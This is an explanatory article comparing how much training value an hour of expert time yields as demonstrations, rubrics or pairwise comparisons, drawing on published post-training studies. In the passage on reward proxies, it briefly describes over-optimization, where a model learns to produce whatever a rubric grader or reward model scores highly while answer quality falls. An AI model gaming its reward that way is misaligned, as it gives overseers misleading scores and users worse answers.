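# What an Hour of Expert Time Buys as Demonstrations, Rubrics or Comparisons

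## Three ways to record an expert's judgment, and how to count their cost

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet and books. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. For questions in medicine, law or science, they often pay specialists to supply the training material for this stage. A specialist can write a demonstration, which is a complete answer for the model to imitate. They can also make a comparison (or pairwise preference label) by reading two answers to the same task and marking the better one, or write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers.

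Suppose a developer has 100 hours of a commercial lawyer's time to make a model better at reviewing contracts. The lawyer could provide demonstrations, rubrics or comparisons. These formats differ in how much of the lawyer's knowledge they can record in an hour, and in how much of that record a training algorithm can use.

### One clause in three formats

Consider an invented task. A retailer is about to sign up for a payment service, and the contract contains an indemnification clause, a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other. It reads: "Vendor shall indemnify Customer for sums that a court finally awards to third parties as a result of Vendor's gross negligence. Vendor's total liability, including under this clause, shall not exceed three months of fees." Does the clause protect the client? The lawyer's demonstration might run:

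> This indemnity barely protects you. The vendor pays only after a court has made a final award to a third party, so you would bear your own legal fees and any settlement. It pays only for gross negligence, which is hard to prove and may well not cover an ordinary data breach. Its payment is also capped at three months of fees. I would ask for a duty to "defend, indemnify and hold harmless", replace "gross negligence" with "negligence or breach of this Agreement", and exclude the indemnity from the cap.

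For a comparison, the lawyer reads two answers written by a model. Answer A is four paragraphs long, concludes that the clause protects the client because the vendor "shall indemnify", and never mentions the cap. Answer B is six lines long. It concludes that the protection is weak and catches both the cap and the gross negligence threshold, but misses the point about legal fees and settlements. The lawyer picks B, and the record consists of the question, the two answers and one mark, without the lawyer's reasons. B may have won because of the cap, the threshold or its brevity, and only many more comparisons could show which. The lawyer also noticed that both answers overlooked the legal fees, but a choice between them can't record that.

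A short rubric for the same question keeps the reasons and drops the prose. The last column shows how Answer B fares.

| Criterion | Points | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the clause gives the client little protection | 5 | met |
| Points out that the three-month cap applies to the indemnity | 5 | met |
| Points out that legal fees and settlements fall on the client | 4 | unmet |
| Points out that ordinary negligence falls outside the clause | 3 | met |
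| Proposes replacement wording | 2 | unmet |
| Claims that the vendor must pay for the client's defence | −4 | unmet |

Good rubrics are harder to write than this one suggests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that are independent of one another and that a grader can verify one by one. The criteria in the lawyer's draft are not independent. An answer that wrongly says the vendor pays for the defence will also fail to point out that the client pays, so it loses eight of a possible 23 points for a single misreading.

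### How each format trains a model

Demonstrations train a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training program gives the model the clause and the question, looks up the probability that the model assigns to the lawyer's first word, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. It does the same for each following word, given the lawyer's words up to that point. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, write the quantity to minimize as

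$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstration, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces exactly that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, so the model receives a target at every position. The loss gives "hard to prove" and "three months of fees" the same standing, token for token, and the model picks up the lawyer's tone along with the law. It receives no example of an answer to avoid. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draws the contrast with preference training at this point: SFT works token by token towards one specific response, whereas preference training works on whole responses and conveys what a better one looks like, and also what a worse one looks like.

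Comparisons need an extra assumption before they can train anything, because a mark beside Answer B is not a number. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. Each answer has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that a judge picks one answer over another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

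A developer makes a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model, so that it produces a single number, and training it to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the reward model scores B 1.5 points above A, it gives the lawyer's choice a probability of 82% and the loss is 0.20. If it scores B 1.5 points below A, the probability falls to 18% and the loss rises to 1.70, so training raises B's score relative to A's. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore teach the model to rank answers, but they cannot establish whether even the better one is fit to send to a client.

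In reinforcement learning, the model in training then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, since the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this sequence to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The demonstrations came first and the comparisons built on them, so a developer may well be deciding how to divide the 100 hours between formats rather than choosing one.

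*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that replaces the separate reward model with a score computed from the model being trained, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. This score measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under a frozen reference copy of the model, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training resists moving away from that copy. Putting the score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that trains the model directly. Each update raises the probability of Answer B and lowers that of Answer A, and makes a larger change when the model currently has them in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run, but the model writes no new answers during training and learns only from the recorded pairs.

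With a rubric, reinforcement learning gets its reward from the criteria themselves. The model in training writes an answer, and a second language model, the model grader, judges each criterion met or unmet. A formula then turns the verdicts into a score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version that allows for negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

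Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Answer B gets 5 + 5 + 3 points for what it contains and 4 for avoiding an error, for a total of 17 out of 23, or 0.74. Answer A gets only the 4 points for avoiding that error, so it scores 4 out of 23, or 0.17, the same as a blank page would.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) word such pitfalls positively ("avoids claiming that...") and take a plain weighted average, which gives the same number. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Their experiments covered medicine and science, and other models had written most of the rubrics. The model in training produced 16 answers to each prompt, and the grader scored them all. The training algorithm favours answers that score above their group's average.

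Both kinds of reward are only proxies for the lawyer's opinion. Lambert describes over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising during training while the quality of the answers falls. A rubric reward carries the same risk, since the model can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly. A demonstration gives the model no score to maximize, but a model trained by imitation will also copy the lawyer's mistakes.

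### What an hour yields

Four quantities help to compare the formats:

$$\text{signal per hour} \approx \text{items per hour} \times \text{information per item} \times \text{uses per item} \times \text{share that carries over}$$

An item is one finished unit of expert work, whether a demonstration, a rubric or a comparison. The product is only an accounting tool, since its factors interact and a second use of an item usually adds less than the first. It is useful because it keeps people from choosing a format on one factor alone, such as the speed of comparisons or the richness of demonstrations.

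Items per hour is the easiest factor to count and the easiest to inflate. Ouyang and colleagues sped up their collection by having contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, but the contractor did not make 36 separate judgments, because anyone who puts B above A and A above C has already ranked B above C. The ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits, roughly half of what 36 independent choices could carry. Because the comparisons overlapped, the reward model overfitted after a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, so they had to treat each ranking as one unit.

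A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit of information, and less when the expert sometimes errs. The rubric for the indemnification clause records six criteria and their weights. The demonstration is about a hundred words long, but many of those words give a capable model no new information because it could have written them unaided.

The number of uses can mean the number of training passes over an item or the number of new answers that the item helps to judge. Ouyang and colleagues went through their demonstrations 16 times, and found that the extra passes improved people's ratings of the model even though a standard check showed overfitting after the first. Repetition harms reward models sooner, and Lambert gives a single pass as the most common practice. To judge new answers, a developer can apply a rubric to every answer that any model gives to its question. A comparison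 contributes indirectly, through the reward model that it helped to train. Under plain SFT a demonstration isn't used to judge answers, but a developer can also use it as a reference answer from which a model drafts a rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues did with the reference answers in their datasets.

The share that carries over is the part of the signal that still helps when the developer moves to a newer model or a different task. The lawyer's verdict compares Answers A and B, which a newer model might never write. The rubric would still apply to that model's answers, but only to those about this clause.

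Setup time also has to be divided among the items. Before the lawyer finishes an item, the developer has to find the lawyer, write instructions and set up a review procedure, and the lawyer has to learn the task. Ouyang and colleagues gave a screening test, trained the roughly 40 contractors they selected, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. If $F$ is the setup time in hours and $m$ is the time for one more item, then $N$ items take an average of $F/N + m$ hours each. Suppose the lawyer needs 20 hours of preparation to compare answers and 30 to write sound rubrics. In a 100-hour project, the extra ten hours use up an eighth of the 80 that would otherwise remain. In a 25-hour pilot, the lawyer would run out of time before writing any rubrics. In their study of annotation budgets, Raghavendra and colleagues leave out these differences by assuming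 that the prompts already exist and that engineering labour costs the same for SFT and preference data. That is reasonable for a large project already under way, but much less so for a developer with one lawyer and 100 hours.

Writing a rubric and scoring answers with it are separate jobs, and published figures for time per item may refer to either. The lawyer writes the indemnification rubric once, but a person or model must then apply it to every answer. At an assumed five minutes per answer, a lawyer would need 80 minutes to score the 16 answers that one prompt produces in a single round of training, and a training run covers thousands of prompts. Using rubrics for training therefore depends on having a model do the scoring, and an expert must spend some time checking that its scores match the lawyer's.

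### Hours spent on benchmarks

Many of the best-documented expert hours went into benchmarks, which are tests for comparing models. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. Such projects give a fair idea of how much work it takes for physicians to write criteria, but they are weaker evidence about the work needed for training data. Benchmarks justify several rounds of review because a faulty item distorts the score of every model tested. A developer may do better to accept some errors in training data and buy more items, since each is one among thousands. The hours spent on a benchmark also don't show how much a model would improve by training on it.

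The two uses, training and evaluation, can overlap. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others, and one version used the physicians' own rubrics as the reward. That experiment is direct evidence of what such rubrics teach a model, but its costs are harder to interpret because the physicians had worked to the standard of a test. For InstructGPT, the same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and carried out the main evaluations, so their total hours would overstate the cost of the training data alone.

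## The case for demonstrations as the richest signal

People who favour demonstrations argue first that a single answer contains much of the job. SFT trains the model on every word of the lawyer's answer about the indemnification clause, and it changes the model most at the words the model had assigned a low probability.

Their second argument is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model has already tried. Suppose a model writes a sound contract review once in a thousand attempts. With 16 attempts per prompt, as in the rubric experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, only about 1.6% of prompts would yield a sound review to reward. A rubric reduces this problem by giving partial credit to poor answers, but a demonstration avoids it because the lawyer supplies the good answer.

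The third argument is that a few demonstrations are enough, because pretraining has already given the model the knowledge it needs. Most of the experiments test this argument, but it is somewhat at odds with the second. If the model already has the ability, the expert only shows it when and how to use it, and a few examples seem unlikely to supply an ability the model lacks.

### A thousand examples for a chat assistant

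*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made the claim about small sets famous. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, the researchers ran SFT on LLaMA 65B, which had only been pretrained, using 1,000 prompts and answers. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing dataset of language tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 answers themselves, in a uniform tone. They chose the Stack Exchange examples largely by user votes, taking the highest-scoring questions and keeping the top answer if it had at least ten points. They also dropped answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

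Crowd workers then compared the resulting model with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer it to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. The comparison models date from April 2023, so the result is now useful mainly as evidence about how many examples a model needs.

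Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of training-set size on a smaller model of 7 billion parameters, using ChatGPT to grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Training on Stack Exchange's varied questions produced better answers than training on wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Enlarging the filtered set up to 16-fold did not improve the grade.

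For anyone who pays people to write, the researchers' most telling result came from adding 30 dialogues to the training data. The original 1,000 examples included no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. The researchers then wrote 10 dialogues, edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained again with all 30 included. Failures fell to 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Ten chats are a tiny test, but the change is large, and people had written or edited every added example.

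### The same idea in mathematics

Chat is an easy test, and a model might pick up a helpful tone from 1,000 examples without getting better at hard problems. In 2025 two groups tried small training sets on competition mathematics. Both trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba already trained to follow instructions. Both tested it on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

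For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace (the working a model writes out before its answer) and a solution for each. They removed badly formatted items and nearly all the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then selected 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

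In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817. They first dropped problems that a small mathematics model solved within a few attempts, then those that the best reasoning models of the day solved too often. Their candidate solutions included official answers, work by human experts and AI specialists, and the output of models such as DeepSeek-R1. After checking the final answers, they studied the solutions that seemed best and selected for the same traits: more detail at the hard steps, less at the easy ones, and frequent checking.

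| Study | Training set | Examples | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | none | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| | random sample of the pool | 1,000 | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| | sample spread evenly over subjects | 1,000 | 26.7% | 91.2% |
| | selected set | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| | whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | none | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| | NuminaMath sample | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
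| | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| | selected set | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |

The gains over the starting model are too large to put down to chance, but the smaller differences are less certain because AIME24 has so few problems. In the first study, the model trained on the selected set solved 15 of them, and the one trained on the random sample solved 11. On MATH500 the gap was 2.4 points, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU hours, against 7 for the selected set, and produced about the same results. But on AIME24 the 95% interval for the whole pool runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the extra data may still have a real benefit. The two studies' AIME24 scores for the untrained model also differ by ten points, apparently because they ran the test differently. The best-known figure for s1, 56.7%, comes from a test in which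 the program appended the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop, so that it kept working.

In the second study, the two large sets differ from the 817 examples in size, in their questions, and in the style and quality of their solutions. The comparison therefore shows that 100,000 mediocre demonstrations can do harm, not that fewer are better. Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more cleanly by giving the same 817 examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size but weaker mathematics in its pretraining. It reached 10.0% on AIME24 and 60.4% on MATH500. The demonstrations did not make up for knowledge that the older model lacked.

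Later work mostly supports the basic result, though the number of examples needed varies. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), training on 1,000 selected examples came within 0.6% of training on the full M23k reasoning dataset, but in mathematics it took 5,000 to match a model trained on 89,000. *CHIMERA* (2026) reports that a compact synthetic set improved a 4-billion-parameter model, while three existing reasoning sets, two of them with more than 100,000 examples, made it worse. The common mistake seems to be adding data of middling quality. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), doubling a mixed-quality set barely changed average accuracy and lowered mathematics accuracy by 4.92%, while enlarging the set by just 0.4% with high-quality examples raised the average.

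Part of the advantage of small sets may come from repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training updates, many passes over a small set of long solutions beat fewer passes over a larger one. Nobody has explained why, and the best size depends on the model and the data. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derive theoretical conditions under which a selected subset beats the full data. These conditions depend on how much data there is and how good it is.

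### Whose work the demonstrations record

This is decent evidence that small sets can suffice, but much weaker evidence for paying an expert to write one. Gemini wrote every solution that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on, even for 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability that came with handwritten solutions. A grading model marked only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's in a later version. They describe the resulting model as better, and no expert had to write anything new to improve it.

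People wrote some of the solutions in the pool for LIMO, but a side experiment suggests that these were not essential. Ye and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write all the solutions to 500 problems from past AIME exams, then trained the same Qwen model on them. The model scored 51.5% on AIME24, compared with 57.1% when trained on LIMO's full set of 817 examples.

They also sorted solutions to another 500 problems into five levels of quality, regardless of who or what had written them. Training on the top level gave about 15 points more on AIME24 than training on the bottom one, where solutions listed the basic steps with little explanation and hardly any checking. Experts often write this way for one another. A mathematician or lawyer told only to "write the answer" may well produce a correct text that a model learns little from, and time spent on the instructions could help more than time spent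 on extra items.

Selection also contributed a lot to these results. The 750 forum posts in LIMA were free, and thousands of strangers had already voted on them. s1 kept only 1.7% of its pool. An expert who solves unfiltered tasks produces data closer to the random sample in the table. Developers can cheaply reproduce part of the filter by running their model on candidate tasks first and sending the expert only the ones it fails.

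This literature therefore contains few demonstrations that people wrote specifically for training and whose effect was measured. The clearest examples are the 200 answers and handful of dialogues that AI researchers wrote for LIMA, answering questions inspired by their own interests and those of their friends.

### Whether the gains stop

If demonstrations only unlock what a model already knows, the benefit should level off quickly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, checked this on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. They trained models from the Llama and Mistral families on sets that grew from 100 to as many as 10,000 examples. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

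$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Each further gain takes more examples than the last, but the curves did not flatten within the range the study tested. The study comes from Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the answer, but its breakdown of errors is still informative. Formatting mistakes had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, while reasoning mistakes kept declining with more data.

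Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the first copy's 84% of the time, often choosing a chatty wrong answer over a terse right one. This casts doubt on the original evidence for the hypothesis, which rested on preferences of this kind.

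A further experiment tested whether demonstrations can add knowledge. The researchers collected 100 news events from after the model's pretraining and trained Llama-3 8B on questions and answers about them. When a new question required one more step of reasoning from the event, the model answered 37% correctly. A copy that had first learned from worked multi-step answers got 55% right, and 71% when the prompt stated the event. A reference document may therefore work better than a demonstration for facts that the lawyer knows and the model doesn't.

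The hypothesis still has defenders. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that its critics attacked a vague version. They replace it with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that makes a model $\theta$ reach a score $\delta$ on a task $T$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

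A program here can be a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small patch to the model's parameters. The hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many hard tasks if it can call on a pretrained model. Without further training, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

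They concede that performance levels off. Even their largest programs did not substantially improve on 78.4%, and they suggest that reaching the ceiling might take considerably more information. The two groups largely measure different things, one how little data a model needs to reach a good score and the other how long it keeps improving. Both results are consistent with the first few demonstrations of a task being worth far more than the thousandth.

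The defence is less helpful for estimating labour costs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program but not the work of finding it, which took many trial runs and access to a full training set. An expert might have to write hundreds of demonstrations before anyone knew which ten mattered.

### Where the case is strongest

Demonstrations look like the best use of an hour when the model has to learn a new format or procedure. Thirty dialogues taught a model that answered single questions to hold a conversation, and 100 examples fixed most of the formatting errors counted above. A law firm that wants every contract review to open with a verdict, list the client's exposure and end with replacement wording could probably teach a model that format with a few dozen examples.

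The case for demonstrations is also strong when the model can't yet make a good attempt, because a judge then has nothing useful to compare or score. In the later study of annotation budgets, Raghavendra and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining often answered mathematics problems with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. Preference training alone did little for them. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations before preference training raised GSM8K scores by 15–20%. This only works if the model has the underlying knowledge, as the failure of the older Qwen model shows. A quick check is to put two or three worked examples in the prompt. If the answers improve sharply, the model probably has the knowledge, and training on demonstrations should make the improvement permanent.

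Demonstrations also suit short tasks better because the expert has to write the whole answer. The LIMA researchers wrote answers averaging 334 tokens, or roughly 250 words. A training example in the LIMO experiments could run to 16,384 tokens, or around 12,000 words, much of it routine working and checks. A reasoning model produces text like that in minutes. A lawyer asked for a full written review of a 60-page contract would spend most of the day on sentences that the model could already write.

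## The case for comparisons as the quickest judgment

The lawyer could read two model-written reviews of that 60-page contract and pick the better one, instead of writing a review. Supporters of comparisons expect this to be faster, because people recognize good work more quickly than they produce it. They also expect it to produce a better model. A demonstration can be no better than its writer can make it, but people can often judge work they couldn't have done themselves, so a model trained on their judgments might outperform them.

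Academic and industrial tests keep finding that training a reward model on comparisons like the lawyer's, then using it for reinforcement learning, works better than training directly on the pairs, as DPO does. This is surprising because the reward model can't hold more information about the lawyer's opinions than the comparisons it learned from, and the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce equally good models under idealized assumptions. It also tests several explanations for the gap on a summarization task, and finds the least evidence against the hypothesis that, for many tasks, a good judge is less complicated than a good writer. The reward model is then fairly easy to learn, and reinforcement learning has to search only among writers that such a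 judge would score highly. This hypothesis concerns what a machine can learn from a fixed set of comparisons, and doesn't tell a developer how long an expert needs to make one.

### Timing the labelers on novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) made the original measurement in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, to summarize novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage, then summarized the summaries until only one remained. Labelers paid by the hour wrote their own summaries as demonstrations. They also read pairs of the model's summaries and chose the better one. The table gives the estimated minutes per item for passages taken straight from a book.

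| Item | Reading the passage | Writing or judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| One comparison | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| One of three comparisons on the same passage | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Wu and colleagues describe comparisons as about twice as fast as demonstrations when reading time is excluded, though the times they report give a ratio nearer 2.7. With reading time included, a comparison took about 40% less time than a demonstration. The advantage was large only when labelers made three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time across them. A comparison was then nearly three times as fast as a demonstration according to the estimates, and the measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes per comparison.

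The three comparisons usually covered every pairing of the same three summaries, so a labeler had to read three summaries rather than six. This probably explains the extra speed. As with the InstructGPT rankings, the overlap also reduces the information in each set, from at most 3 bits to at most 2.58.

The researchers also briefly tried to get several demonstrations from each reading by asking for summaries of different lengths, but they stopped because the summaries were so similar. After reading a text once, a person can make several judgments more easily than write several distinct summaries, and much of the measured advantage of comparisons depends on this.

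### The same labelers, more demonstrations

Collecting comparisons quickly is of little use if the model learns nothing from them. Wu and colleagues tested whether labelers who had already written thousands of demonstrations should keep writing or switch to comparisons. They trained three versions of a 6-billion-parameter model on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations of passage summaries. They then collected about 5,000 comparisons of the first model's summaries and about 10,000 of the second's, and ran one round of reinforcement learning on each of those two models.

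The model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as the one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. The model trained on 10,000 of each significantly outperformed the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were therefore about as useful per label as demonstrations at the smaller size, and more useful at the larger size as the returns to imitation diminished. They also took less time at both sizes. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 2.3 per comparison, the smaller mixed set took about 730 hours, against 1,080 for 10,000 demonstrations, and the larger one took about 1,470 hours, against 2,170 for 20,000 demonstrations.

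This is better evidence than OpenAI had before, because the same trained labelers produced both the demonstrations and the comparisons. In an earlier summarization project, reinforcement learning beat imitation of summaries scraped from Reddit, but many of those summaries were poor.

Even so, every model trained on comparisons in this experiment had first been trained on at least 5,000 demonstrations. Wu and colleagues claim an advantage for comparisons only once the model has reached a certain quality. At their labelers' pace, the lawyer's full 100 hours would yield about 920 demonstrations, far too few to reach the experiment's first measurement. A current model starts out much more capable than GPT-3 did, and the LIMA results suggest that it needs far fewer demonstrations to become usable. Comparisons therefore probably overtake demonstrations earlier now, but this experiment can't show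 how much earlier.

### Ten minutes to check two answers

Comparisons had a smaller speed advantage when the answers needed checking. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web, opening pages and quoting passages as references. Contractors used the same browser to research and write 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each. They also made 21,548 comparisons, which took about 10 minutes each. At those rates, a contractor could complete about four demonstrations or six comparisons in an hour.

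Nakano and colleagues give no breakdown of the ten minutes, but their procedure suggests that checking sources took most of the time. The contractor read the question and the first answer, rated how far each source could be trusted, and marked every claim in the answer for its relevance and for how well the references supported it. After doing the same for the second answer, the contractor rated the pair on several points and then gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, contractors could skip everything except the verdict in nine out of ten comparisons, yet the average was still about ten minutes. Unless contractors filled in the optional parts anyway, a careful verdict seems to need much of this work even when it isn't recorded.

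The contractors wrote down their reasons, but the team had found no good way to train on them. Training used only the final verdict and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. The researchers tried making the reward model predict some of the other annotations too, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

The verdicts alone improved the model. When the largest version wrote 64 answers to a question and the reward model selected one, people preferred the selected answer to the plain imitation model's 68% of the time. They preferred it to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, which supports the idea that comparisons can make a model better than its demonstrators. That support is qualified because the judges used the same procedure as the people who supplied the training comparisons, and because writing 64 answers per question takes a lot of extra computation. With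 reinforcement learning against the same reward model and a single answer per question, people preferred the result to the imitation model's answer only 58% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the demonstrations raised the model's reward score by 0.13, which on their scale corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons against the model trained on half as many. Another doubling would have taken about 1,550 hours. The 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model took about 2,700. By a rough calculation, an hour of comparisons improved the results somewhat more than an hour of extra demonstrations would have when the model gave one answer per question, and considerably more when the reward model chose the best of 64.

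### Meta's switch from written answers

Meta made the largest publicly known use of comparisons when it built the chat versions of its open Llama 2 models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that many on the team at first preferred demonstrations because each one carries a denser signal. The team replaced millions of examples from outside datasets with a smaller number of careful ones from paid vendors, which notably improved the results. It then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the newly trained model's answers were often as good as the human ones. The team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and shifted its effort to comparisons, eventually collecting 1,418,091, or about 51 for every demonstration.

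Any developer can easily repeat the 180-example check. Once a model's answers are as good as the lawyer's, training it on another answer the lawyer has written will improve it little, but the lawyer's choice between two of the model's own answers can still help it learn to produce the better one.

Touvron and colleagues give a second reason to prefer comparisons: annotators vary less when they compare answers than when they write them. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their answers learns the poor ones along with the good. Touvron and colleagues argue that with comparisons, the reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores. They also call reinforcement learning effective for its cost and time, but they report no labeling hours and no experiment at equal cost. Their switch to comparisons shows what a well-funded team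 chose after seeing its own data, but not what an hour of each format was worth.

The conditions also suited comparisons. The annotators wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted from an answer. The answers averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words, so reading two takes a minute or two.

However, the team needed new comparisons every week, drawn from the latest versions of the chat model, to keep the reward model accurate as the chat model's answers changed. Many choices were also close. Annotators marked how much better the preferred answer was, and the reward model for helpfulness agreed with them on 81% of the pairs they called significantly different. It agreed on only 55%, little better than chance, when the difference was negligible or they were unsure. If a stronger model's two answers tend to be closer in quality, more of an expert's choices will fall into this second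 group.

### What later practice kept and dropped

All three projects predate current reasoning models, but their sequence of demonstrations followed by comparisons has lasted. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still assigns format and basic instruction-following to SFT, and style and hard-to-quantify preferences to training on comparisons. He adds that many papers tried to get the same results with a limited amount of SFT, but later work repeatedly found preference training hard to do without.

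Comparisons are a smaller part of post-training than they were in early 2023, when they were central to it. Developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, to improve performance in areas such as mathematics. No program can check a contract review like this, so comparisons are still an option for the lawyer's task. Developers also rely less on people to make comparisons. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, observe that recent work increasingly takes preferences from a strong language model, which costs far less.

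Their own experiment used the kind of reasons that went unused in WebGPT. Annotators read a document, a deliberately hard question about it, and two long answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Picking the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, the task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. The Llama model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and every step produced a new pair for training.

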